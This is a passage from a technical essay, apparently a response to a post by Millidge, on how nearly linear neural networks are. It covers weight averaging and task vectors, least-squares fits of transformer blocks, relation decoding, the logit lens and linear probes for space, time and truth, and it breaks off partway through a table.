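The first neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are both $1$, and the second neuron's are both $-1$. Swapping the neurons gives a network that computes the same function. But if we average the weights of the two networks, every weight is zero, and so is the output.

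Networks trained from different random starts can have their neurons in different orders, so one has to match the neurons before averaging the weights. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) cites earlier work in which averaging helped such networks after their neurons were matched. Copies of one model fine-tuned from the same weights start with their neurons already matched.

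Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. A commenter on Millidge's post pointed to work in which language models often ended in disconnected regions of low loss and used different mechanisms to classify their inputs. Millidge replied that symmetries, such as the order of neurons, make networks look disconnected by default, and that the regions become connected once you account for these symmetries. This would explain the two-neuron example, but reordering neurons doesn't change a network's mechanism, so symmetries may not explain the cases the commenter cited.

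Millidge also cited averages of checkpoints from a single training run, which he said perform better than any of the individual checkpoints. This can happen if the weights move randomly around a minimum late in training. Near a minimum, the excess loss is roughly proportional to the squared distance from it. If ten checkpoints are scattered independently around the minimum, each with an expected excess loss of 0.1, their average has an expected excess loss of 0.01. Real checkpoints are correlated, so the gain is smaller. This explanation works even if the network's output isn't linear in its weights, because it only requires the loss to be bowl-shaped in a small region.

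### Adding task vectors

Averaging fine-tuned models is a special case of adding task vectors. If $T$ models start from the same weights $\theta_0$ and have task vectors $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_T$, their average is

$$\theta_0+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_t.$$

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether near-linearity explains why such sums work. They fine-tuned the image network of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, separately on eight tasks, such as recognising car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits. They multiplied all eight task vectors by a common factor and added them to the original weights. If the network were nearly linear over these distances, replacing it with its first-order expansion would make little difference.

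| Network and task vectors | Average accuracy, small model (ViT-B/32) | Average accuracy, large model (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, no task vectors | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary network and ordinary task vectors | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Linearised network and the same task vectors | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| Linearised network and task vectors trained in it | 76.5% | 88.5% |

The expansion reduced accuracy by 14 points in the small model and 10 in the large one, so the nonlinear part of the network contributes to the success of task vectors. However, fine-tuning the linearised network worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, though the advantage was smaller for the large model.

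Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced interference between tasks. In the small model, the ordinary network kept 76.5 per cent of its single-task accuracy after the task vectors were added, while the linearised network kept 81.9 per cent with the same vectors. The linearised network was still less accurate overall because its single-task accuracy was lower.

What task addition requires, they argue, is weight disentanglement. This means that each task vector changes the output only for inputs from its own task, so for an input $x$ from task $i$,

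$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t\alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_i\tau_i).$$

A function can satisfy this condition without being linear in its weights. One example is $\theta_1^2x_1+\theta_2^3x_2$, where both weights start at 1, $x_2$ is zero in the first task, and $x_1$ is zero in the second. If fine-tuning on the first task raises $\theta_1$ to 3 and fine-tuning on the second raises $\theta_2$ to 2, adding both changes to the starting weights gives the correct output for both tasks. The first-order expansion is wrong for both, because its coefficients are 5 and 4 instead of 9 and 8.

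Conversely, the model $\theta x$ is exactly linear in its weight $\theta$, but if fine-tuning on one task raises $\theta$ by 1 and fine-tuning on another lowers it by 1, adding the task vectors cancels both changes. Linearity in the weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for task vectors to add well.

In CLIP, the tasks interfered little close to the original weights, but interference increased when the task vectors were scaled up. Low interference also required pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment with the small model starting from random weights, fine-tuning on single tasks gave an average accuracy of 48.5 per cent. Adding the task vectors gave only 5.5 per cent, almost the same as the untrained network's 5.3 per cent. All eight models had started from the same weights, so a shared starting point is not enough to make adding task vectors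 work.

### Combining low-rank updates

A LoRA stores the change to a weight matrix as a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 LoRA has 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Millidge wrote that mixing LoRAs works "about how you would expect", but gave no measurements.

There are two ways to mix them, with different results. Adding the products, $B_1A_1+B_2A_2$, is the same as adding task vectors. Adding the thin matrices first gives

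$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)=B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1,$$

and the last two terms belong to neither fine-tuned model. They appear even in a single linear layer, because the layer's output depends on the product of the numbers that training adjusts.

Each row of $A$ and its matching column of $B$ form a rank-one edit that responds to one direction in the activations. The shared starting point matters here too, because the same edit might respond to an unrelated feature in a model with different activations.

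### When merging fails

Even models fine-tuned from the same base don't always merge well. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that some combinations of specialised language models perform far worse after merging, regardless of the merging method. Incompatibility between the models' internal representations predicted these failures, while conflicts between their weight changes hardly did. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Cao and colleagues measured this incompatibility by how much the distributions of hidden activations differed between models. The survey also reports that whether a model merges well depends on the method and on the other tasks involved.

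Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, prove that tasks don't interfere if they rely on separate sets of columns in the weight matrices. If task $j$ changes only columns that don't affect the output on task $t$, then

$$\tau_j\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)=0\quad\text{for every input } x \text{ from task } t,$$

so to first order, adding $\tau_j$ leaves the output on task $t$ unchanged. The proof assumes that the first-order expansion holds, which ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP violated. The researchers also acknowledge that real tasks often share columns.

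As indirect evidence for such separation, they report that the columns in a pretrained CLIP model are nearly perpendicular. This is weak evidence, because random vectors with 768 entries are typically within about 2 degrees of a right angle. They propose penalising overlap between the columns of the weight changes during fine-tuning, and report that this improved several methods for adding task vectors. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) also adds a penalty to prevent interference, but applies it while fine-tuning a linearised network.

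### Merging and stored features

A small calculation shows why internal representations could matter so much for merging. Suppose two fine-tuned models store the same feature along directions $a_1$ and $a_2$, and their next layers read it with $b_1$ and $b_2$, where $b_1\cdot a_1=b_2\cdot a_2=1$. If we average the weights that write the feature and the weights that read it, the merged model reads a feature of value 1 as

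$$\frac{b_1+b_2}{2}\cdot\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}=\frac{2+b_1\cdot a_2+b_2\cdot a_1}{4}.$$

The reading is 1 if both models use the same direction and the same probe, one half if each model's probe is perpendicular to the other's direction, and zero if the two models use opposite directions and probes. Fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model helps because the copies start with the same directions and may keep them.

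But merging would work just as well if both models stored the feature in the same nonlinear way. If both place the months on the same circle, averaging the weights that write them leaves the circle unchanged. If one model's circle is rotated by 180 degrees relative to the other's, averaging moves every month to the centre. Successful merging therefore suggests that the models share a code, but it doesn't show whether that code uses one direction per feature.

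The kernel results support Millidge's claim even less. A network that stayed exactly linear in its weights would keep the hidden activations it had at random initialization, including any features stored along curves. Training Othello-GPT made the board far easier to read from its hidden activations than from those of an untrained network, so the activations must have changed considerably. A network can therefore learn linear directions while being strongly nonlinear in its weights, and to learn them in its hidden layers, it must leave the regime in which its kernel stays constant.

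## How nearly linear the map from layer to layer is

Only one item on Millidge's list, the logit lens, concerned whether a later layer is a nearly linear function of an earlier one. Researchers have since measured this directly in transformers, with the weights held fixed. Their scores range from 0.99 to below 0.1, and much of the spread comes from differences in what they count as a block's output.

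### Fitting the best linear map

The usual method is to run a model over some text and record, for each token, the vector $x$ that enters a block and the vector $y$ that leaves it. Least squares then finds the matrix $W$ and constant vector $c$ with the smallest total squared error. The share of the variance that this map explains is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum\|y-Wx-c\|^2}{\sum\|y-\bar y\|^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average output. A score of 1 means that the block is exactly linear on these inputs, and a score of 0 means that the map does no better than always predicting the average.

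As with probes, the map should be scored on tokens not used to fit it. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, $W$ has 4,096 parameters per output entry. Even if the outputs were pure noise, a map fitted by least squares to 8,192 tokens would explain about half of their variance, but it would fail on new tokens.

### The residual connection

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, compared successive layers of GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other language models. Their linearity score equals $R^2$ on the tokens used for the fit. The score was close to 1 in every model, with a headline figure of 0.99.

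Here $y$ was the whole residual stream after the block, which includes the block's input. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the input and scored only what the block added, linearity fell considerably. They also found that the vector a block adds has a small norm compared with the stream.

Recall the block that adds a vector of length 1 to a stream of length 10. If the added vector is perpendicular to the stream, the new squared length is 101, and the identity map explains

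$$1-\frac{1}{101}\approx 99\%$$

of the result. (For variances, the lengths are measured from the average vector.)

Counting the input as part of the output changes only the denominator of $R^2$. If $W$ is the best linear map for what the block adds, then $W$ plus the identity is the best map for the whole stream, and both make the same errors. In the example, the stream score is 0.992 if the block's contribution is 20 per cent linear and 0.999 if it is 90 per cent linear, so we can learn almost nothing about the block from a score of 0.99.

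A network can also score high between neighbouring layers but low from its first layer to its last. If each of 32 blocks adds a perpendicular vector 0.3 times as long as its input, the identity map explains 92 per cent of the variance across each block but only 6 per cent across all 32.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also pretrained small models with a penalty that pushed the vectors of successive layers to point in similar directions. This made the blocks' contributions less linear. The researchers suggest that the models compensated for the smaller changes between layers with stronger nonlinear processing. During ordinary pretraining, the stream gradually became less linear. Fine-tuning made the blocks' contributions more linear in all seven models and on all four tasks they tried.

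### Single feed-forward blocks

A whole transformer block can get a low score even without being very nonlinear, because a linear map that receives only the current token's vector lacks the information that attention brings in from other tokens. Feed-forward blocks use only the current token's vector, so they allow a fairer test.

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted a linear map to every feed-forward block in three small models, each with 12 blocks and 768 dimensions, and measured the held-out $R^2$, excluding the residual connection. Whipp then replaced the blocks with their linear maps, one at a time, and measured the change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A model that guesses evenly among 20 tokens has a perplexity of 20.

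| Model | Range of $R^2$ over 12 blocks | Second block: $R^2$ and rise in perplexity | Eleventh block: $R^2$ and rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22 to 0.996 | 0.95, +1.1 | 0.67, +5.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.45 to 0.99 | 0.45, +63 | 0.86, +12 |
| llama-160m | 0.37 to 0.98 | 0.47, +19 | 0.56, +8.8 |

GPT-2's original perplexity on this text was about 64, so replacing its second feed-forward block raised it by less than 2 per cent. Linearity did not follow a common trend with depth across the models. GPT-2 was most linear in its third block and least linear in its ninth, while Pythia became more linear towards the end. Each model's pattern hardly changed when Whipp replaced the Wikipedia text with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles.

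Whipp concludes that linearity is learned and doesn't come from the architecture, because GPT-2 and Pythia-160m differ in linearity despite having the same size and activation function. But Pythia, unlike GPT-2, runs attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel, and it encodes word positions differently. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, found a similar gap between the two families and thinks these differences are the likely cause. Settling this would require training the same design several times, on different data or from different random starts, which neither researcher did.

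Whipp also warns that a block can appear less linear than it is if the linear map fitted to it has not finished training. The exact least-squares solution explained 95 per cent of the variance in GPT-2's second block, but a map trained by gradient descent for 3,000 steps explained only about 25 per cent. Gradient descent is slow here because the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others, and the map needed about 50,000 steps to converge. This casts some doubt on *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (Zhao, Pascual and colleagues, 2021), which reported strong nonlinearity in the middle feed-forward blocks of BERT, an older language model, but trained its linear maps by gradient descent for only three passes through the data.

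Slow convergence can't explain Whipp's own low scores, because those maps are exact. Whipp tried to recover what the linear map missed by adding a small number of products of input features. This raised $R^2$ by less than 0.01 in the typical block and by at most 0.13, so the nonlinear part isn't just a few such products.

### Explained variance and usefulness

A high $R^2$ can come almost entirely from a single direction. GPT-2's third feed-forward block had the highest score in the study, 0.996, but the median $R^2$ for its individual outputs was only 0.16, because one direction with very large variance accounted for almost all of the score. Pythia's first block had a lower total score, 0.92, but a median of 0.89, so the linear fit was good for many more of its outputs.

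Low-variance directions in the residual stream can strongly affect a model's predictions. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, kept only the highest-variance directions of the stream in some of GPT-2's middle blocks. Keeping eight directions preserved about 95 per cent of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 preserved about 99.9 per cent, and perplexity was still 145. A linear map could therefore explain 99 per cent of the stream's variance and still lose most of the information that later blocks depend on.

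The rise in perplexity when a block is replaced by its linear fit shows more directly than $R^2$ how much the model relies on the block's nonlinearity, and the two measures often disagree. Replacing the first feed-forward block of llama-160m raised perplexity by 76 points despite an $R^2$ of 0.96, while replacing GPT-2's first block, with an $R^2$ of 0.79, raised it by only 2.6.

If replacing a block with a linear map barely hurts performance, the block may be nearly linear, or it may do so little that almost any replacement would work. Comparing the replacement with removing the block helps distinguish these cases. When Zhao and colleagues replaced BERT's feed-forward blocks with linear maps, starting from the last, and fine-tuned the model, it did about as badly as when they removed the blocks. They inferred that only the nonlinear part of each block was useful, but maps that had not converged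 could have given the same result. In Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, Salfati found that replacing the entire last block with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71. Skipping only that block's feed-forward part raised it by 3.05, so the linear map did reproduce something useful.

### Larger models

Balogh replaced feed-forward blocks with linear maps, one block at a time, in six models with 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured perplexity on held-out text. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7 per cent. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing a middle block usually raised it by less than 4 per cent, and the smallest increase was 1.9 per cent, but replacing the first block raised it by 513 per cent. These percentages measure how much the model depends on a block's nonlinearity, not the share of variance that a linear map explains.

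The averages also hide a small share of tokens for which the nonlinearity matters a lot. In the middle of GPT-2 Medium, replacing a feed-forward block raised the loss by only 0.003 on the median token, but by 0.45 or more on one token in twenty. Balogh listed the tokens whose loss rose most in one set of Wikipedia articles and checked them in another, and the correlation between the two sets was only 0.04. So whether the nonlinearity matters for a token seems to depend mostly on its context.

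Balogh goes further, claiming that the nonlinear computation in some blocks of GPT-2 Medium was "actively harmful", because perplexity improved by 13.5 per cent after four blocks were made linear and the rest of the model was fine-tuned. But fine-tuning the original model with the same amount of computation improved perplexity more, by 14.8 per cent. Only a version that could mix each linear map with the original block did better than the fine-tuned original, improving perplexity by 17.3 per cent. So the nonlinear blocks may have been less useful than their size suggests, but this comparison doesn't show that they made the model worse.

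Salfati fitted linear maps to whole blocks of Mistral 7B, after subtracting the residual connection. The $R^2$ rose from 0.17 in the first block to 0.58 in the middle and 0.93 in the last. The scores seem to have been measured on the same 8,192 tokens used to fit the maps, and the model has 4,096 dimensions, so overfitting may have inflated them, although Salfati's method reduces this problem by penalising large weights. On the other hand, the maps had no access to other tokens, which would lower the scores. The rise towards the end may be real, but I wouldn't put much weight on the middle values.

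The perplexity results are more reliable because they come from held-out text. Replacing the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity only from about 11.3 to 13, but when Salfati replaced five blocks one after another, it rose by 151 points. The error from each replacement passes along the residual stream, so later linear maps receive inputs unlike those they were fitted to. A block can therefore be nearly linear on its normal inputs even though replacing several blocks greatly raises perplexity.

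Whipp also tested two feed-forward blocks of TinyLlama-1.1B. Linear maps explained only 4 to 7 per cent of the variance, yet using them in place of the blocks raised perplexity by 3 to 5 points, from 19.8. Whipp calls this result "directional only". The model has 2,048 dimensions and the fits used at most about 24,000 tokens, so overfitting may account for part of the low explained variance. None of these measurements covers a model with more than about 7 billion parameters, and current frontier models may behave differently.

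### Linear at each input but not across inputs

Whether a function looks linear depends on the range of its inputs. A ReLU is exactly linear if its inputs are all positive, and strongly nonlinear if they are spread evenly around zero. In *From Alexnet to Transformers*, Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023) measured how close to linear each activation function in trained image networks was on the inputs it received. Residual connections made the activation functions more linear. The leading image networks became more linear on average until 2020, but vision transformers then reversed the trend and were the most nonlinear of the landmark designs. The residual connections in transformers therefore don't guarantee that the functions inside their blocks are close to linear.

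A function can be exactly linear around almost every input and still have no overall linear trend. The absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute, equals $x$ for positive $x$ and $-x$ for negative $x$. But if the inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, the best linear fit is the constant $0.5$, with an $R^2$ of $0$.

Larger ReLU networks work the same way. For a given input, each ReLU multiplies its own input by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off, so the whole network multiplies the input by one matrix and adds one constant vector. Small changes to the input leave the same neurons on and the matrix unchanged. Larger changes turn some neurons on or off, which changes the matrix, and this switching is the network's only source of nonlinearity.

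Language models also contain smooth activation functions, normalisation and attention. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) rewrote their computation as a set of matrices by freezing part of each nonlinear step. For example, the Swish function, used in many language models, is $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(x)$. At $x=2$ the sigmoid is 0.88, and freezing it there gives the linear function $0.88x$. This function gives the correct output, 1.76, at $x=2$, but at $x=-2$ it gives $-1.76$ instead of $-0.24$.

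Golden did this for entire models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the high-precision tests, the matrices reproduced the output for a given text with a relative error of about one in a million. This accuracy isn't evidence that the models are nearly linear, because some matrix always turns one given vector into another. For any nonzero input $x$ and any output $y$,

$$\left(\frac{y\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)x=y.$$

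The frozen matrices are more informative than this one because they come from the model's own operations. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main directions corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "highway". But the matrices apply only to that exact text, and Golden notes that they would be very different for inputs even a short distance away. Despite the paper's title, this property is weaker than the local linearity of a ReLU network, where the same matrix applies throughout a region of inputs.

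### Linear maps for single relations

A more demanding test is to calculate derivatives at a few inputs and check whether they predict the output at others. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, did this for facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Let $s$ be the vector for "Davis" at a middle layer and $o$ the final vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". For eight musicians, Hernandez and colleagues calculated the Jacobian $J_i$, the matrix of derivatives of $o$ with respect to $s$. They then averaged over the eight to get a linear map for the relation:

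$$o\approx\beta\,\bar J s+b,\qquad \bar J=\frac18\sum_i J_i,\qquad b=\frac18\sum_i(o_i-J_i s_i).$$

The number $\beta$ scales the predicted change. They applied the map to other musicians and counted how often its top word matched the model's.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) points out that every differentiable function has a first-order approximation near a given point, so the existence of one doesn't show that the function is linear. If the average Jacobian also works for unseen cases, that suggests the map is linear over the subjects of the relation.

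Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For 48 per cent of them, the map gave the model's answer for most subjects. It failed for others. No linear method they tried matched GPT-J on more than 6 per cent of company chief executives, even though the model correctly named 69 of them. They also inverted the maps to find changes to $s$ that should produce a different answer. These edits tended to work for the relations where the maps predicted well, with a correlation of 0.84, so the maps seem to capture something the model uses.

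The match with the derivatives is loose. A strict first-order approximation would have $\beta=1$, but Hernandez and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2.25 in GPT-J because the Jacobian alone predicted changes that were much too small. They attribute this to normalisation, which discards a vector's length. The test is also lenient, because only the first token of the top answer has to match.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The maps matched the model's answers for 87.5 per cent of capital cities but only 7.5 per cent of people's fathers. Some of the successes are less impressive than they look. When asked which university a person attended, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always returned that word would score 59 per cent.

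Rohweder and colleagues then tested whether they could predict these scores without using the relation. They calculated average Jacobians for the neutral prompt "is known for" and checked how highly these ranked the model's answers to specific questions. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with the success of the linear maps at 0.74. They conclude that success depends largely on what the subject's vector already contains, which fits the finding that relations are more linear when the facts are common in the training text. For example, a country's vector may make its capital prominent, but the name of a person's father is seldom among the first things a model associates with them. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ for each relation using the same subjects they scored, so the percentages are probably somewhat too high.

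Each relation has its own matrix, even if it passes this test perfectly. The prompts "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is" need different matrices. With the rest of the prompt fixed, the answer can be linear in the vector for "France", but the matrix depends on the words around "France", so the computation as a whole is nonlinear.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final readout to a middle layer, in effect replacing the remaining layers with the identity map. Hernandez and colleagues found that the logit lens matched GPT-J's answers much less often than their relation maps did.

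Salfati's results for Mistral 7B show how inaccurate the logit lens can be. Halfway through the network, the model's own readout matched its final prediction for only 5.5 per cent of tokens. A readout trained for that layer, which normalises the vector and then applies a linear map, matched it for 30.2 per cent. About seven-eighths of the way through, the figures were 33.7 and 49.4 per cent. So the middle layers contain more linearly readable information about the next token than the logit lens recovers, but in different coordinates from the final layer. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a linear map plus a constant for each layer. The more recent Jacobian lens uses derivatives averaged over a large collection of text.

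Trained on far more text, the readouts in Salfati's experiments matched the full model's top prediction on 35 to 53 per cent of tokens, depending on the model. The mismatches may occur because the later blocks compute something nonlinear, or because they bring in information from other tokens. Matches are ambiguous too, since a later block can make a large nonlinear change to the activation vector without changing the top prediction.

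## What linear probes and concept erasure show

The readouts that Salfati trained for middle layers are linear probes that predict the next token. Researchers can train a probe on any property they can label, from a word's part of speech to a city's latitude, and much of the evidence for feature directions comes from such probes. If a probe scores well on new examples, the property is linearly accessible on data of that kind. To find out whether the network uses the property, researchers need other experiments, such as ones that erase it from the activations.

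### Two kinds of probe

Suppose a feature is either present ($y=1$) or absent ($y=0$) in each text. A logistic-regression probe estimates the probability that it is present from the activation vector $h$:

$$p(h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the same cross-entropy loss used to train language models, with the correct label in place of the next word.

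A difference-of-means probe needs no such training. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activation vectors of the texts with and without the feature, the probe is

$$p(h)=\sigma(\theta\cdot h+b),\qquad \theta=\mu_+-\mu_-.$$

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) replace this probe's direction $\theta$ with $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ when the training and test data come from the same source, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each one's class mean. They also prove that logistic regression finds this direction given unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes.

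The adjustment removes interference. Take the cat direction $(1,0)$ and the happy direction $(0.6,0.8)$ again, and suppose that happiness is equally common in texts with and without cats. Happiness then cancels out of the difference of means, so $\theta$ is the cat direction. But happiness also makes the activations vary along $(0.6,0.8)$, and multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks $\theta$ along directions of large variation. This tilts $\theta$ towards $(0.8,-0.6)$, the direction of the exact cat probe. Logistic regression produces the same kind of tilt, and neither method needs a list of the interfering features. A probe can work under superposition because it only has to cancel the features that vary in its training data.

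### How the tilt can fail

Suppose the training texts contained no questions, and the feature "is a question" has the direction $(0,1)$. The exact cat probe, $(1,-0.75)$, then outputs 0.25 for a question about a cat, below a threshold of 0.5, so it misses the cat. The plain cat direction would have given 1. The error comes from the tilt that removed the interference from happiness.

The problem is smaller in high dimensions than in two. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and random feature directions, a probe can cancel 500 other features exactly while becoming only about 7 per cent longer. If 26 new features then become active, they typically change the probe's reading by 0.085, compared with 0.08 for a reading along the untilted direction. Random overlaps are therefore unlikely to be the cause if a probe fails badly on new data. The new features may have directions close to the one being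 read, or the probe may rely on a correlation that held only in the training data.

Correlations can mislead a difference-of-means probe even without any noise. If 80 per cent of cat texts are happy but only 20 per cent of the others are, then

$$\theta=(1,0)+0.6\,(0.6,0.8)=(1.36,0.48).$$

This probe gives 1.36 for an unhappy text about a cat and 1.2 for a happy text about a dog, so its output barely distinguishes them. Logistic regression can avoid this if the activations are free of noise. With noise, happiness helps predict whether a training text is about a cat, so using it lowers the probe's loss.

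### From image classes to places and dates

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. They trained one after each block of ResNet-50, a residual network that classifies ImageNet photographs. The probes' error was 99 per cent on the pixels, 94 per cent after the first block and 31 per cent after the last. Later blocks also have more channels, which gives their probes more inputs, but the error fell from 77 to 51 per cent across six blocks with the same number of channels. A layer can't add information about the photograph that the pixels lack, so these blocks must have made existing information easier to read linearly. Training directly favours this only in the last layer.

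Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, applied the method to numerical properties. They ran the names of about 40,000 places through Llama-2 models and trained linear regressions to predict latitude and longitude from the activations on the last token of each name. Other probes predicted when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when headlines appeared. For comparison, they also trained nonlinear probes with 256 hidden neurons. The table gives the share of variance that each kind of probe explained on held-out names for the 70-billion-parameter model.

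| Property | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location, world | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Location, United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Location, New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Death year of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probes did little better than the linear ones, and sometimes did worse. This is good evidence that place and time are linearly accessible, but Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might not represent latitude at all. If it had a separate direction for each country, a probe could add up these directions, weighting each by the country's average latitude, and so place every city at the centre of its country.

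To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for each place as the fraction of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location, so random guessing scores 0.5. The average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes usually put a left-out country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. Features for country membership alone can't easily explain this, although features for larger regions might. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. For places in New York, leaving out a borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from random guessing.

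Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose weights resembled the probes. Setting one neuron's activation to different values changed the decade that the 7-billion-parameter model predicted for a song, a film and a book. The model therefore uses something related to dates, but this doesn't show that it uses the probe's whole direction.

### The truth of statements

Marks and Tegmark asked whether language models represent truth along a linear direction. They wrote simple true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models at the end of each statement. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified over 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish words, even though the two sets differ in both topic and sentence structure.

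A probe might detect probable text instead of true text. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on non-factual text with likely and unlikely endings. These probes did worse than chance on some sets in which true statements tend to be improbable. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which would make the statement false.

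Negated statements show how a probe can confuse truth with something else. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $c$ be 1 if the city is in the country and $-1$ if it isn't. In statements such as "Paris is in France", $t$ and $c$ are always equal, so a probe that computes $t+c$ classifies them all correctly. Adding "not" gives $t$ and $c$ opposite signs, so the probe outputs 0 for every negated statement, whether true or false. Training on both affirmative and negated statements removes this confusion, because $c$ no longer predicts the label. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained this way generalised better.

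They then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how the model labelled Spanish translations. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse.

| Training data and probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
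|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the smaller model, the difference of means changed the output far more than logistic regression, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate. This fits the distinction between a feature's direction and the tilted vector that works best for reading it. The direction in the last row came from the probability of text and misclassifies some sets of statements, but it still changed the model's answers considerably. In the Spanish statements used for this test, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so a successful edit there doesn't show whether the direction represents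 truth or probability. Marks and Tegmark also used only uncontroversial statements, so their tests can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

A model that only predicts text could still benefit from representing truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, and much later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which improved its predictions. They report a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

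### Probes on changed data

Recent studies find that some changes in the data hurt probes much more than others. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested truth probes on medical questions and answers. Changing the register (the style of language) left the truth direction largely intact. Negation still caused failures, and so did moving to another set of questions, even when both sets came from medical exams.

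When a probe fails like this, the model may have lost the information or may hold it in another form. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes trained to predict whether a model's own answer is correct got worse on new tasks, particularly with long answers. New linear probes trained on those tasks still worked well, so the information was linearly accessible on each task, though not with one probe for all of them. Similarly, a linear probe can read the colour of an Othello disc when each player's turns are probed separately, but a single probe does not work for both players' turns. Either the model has no common direction for correctness, or the probes found different indicators of correctness in each dataset.

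Deployed systems have the same difficulty. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models struggled with long contexts and multi-turn conversations. In *Legible Failures* (2026), by contrast, a probe that detected when models mixed up information in their context kept its advantage over the models' own confidence on all six models tested when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. When two of these changed at once, it kept its advantage on five of the six. The probe could keep this advantage even if both it and the models' confidence became less accurate, so this is a weaker kind of robustness than steady accuracy.

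### What a high score can hide

A linear probe can fit many labellings even when there are more texts than dimensions. If the activation vectors have no special alignment, a probe with a constant term can fit half of all labellings of $2(d+1)$ vectors in $d$ dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, it could fit about half of all random labellings of 8,194 texts. Alain and Bengio warned about this problem in early image layers, which can have millions of entries, and reduced the number of entries before training.

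Scoring the probe on new texts helps only if they are new in the relevant way. A probe could learn that "dog" is a noun and "run" is a verb, then score well on new sentences made of the same words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this memorising a probe can do. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which it kept in all sentences, and trained a probe to predict these tags. They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task the probe's selectivity. On activations from ELMo, an older language model, they found the following, in percentages:

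| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
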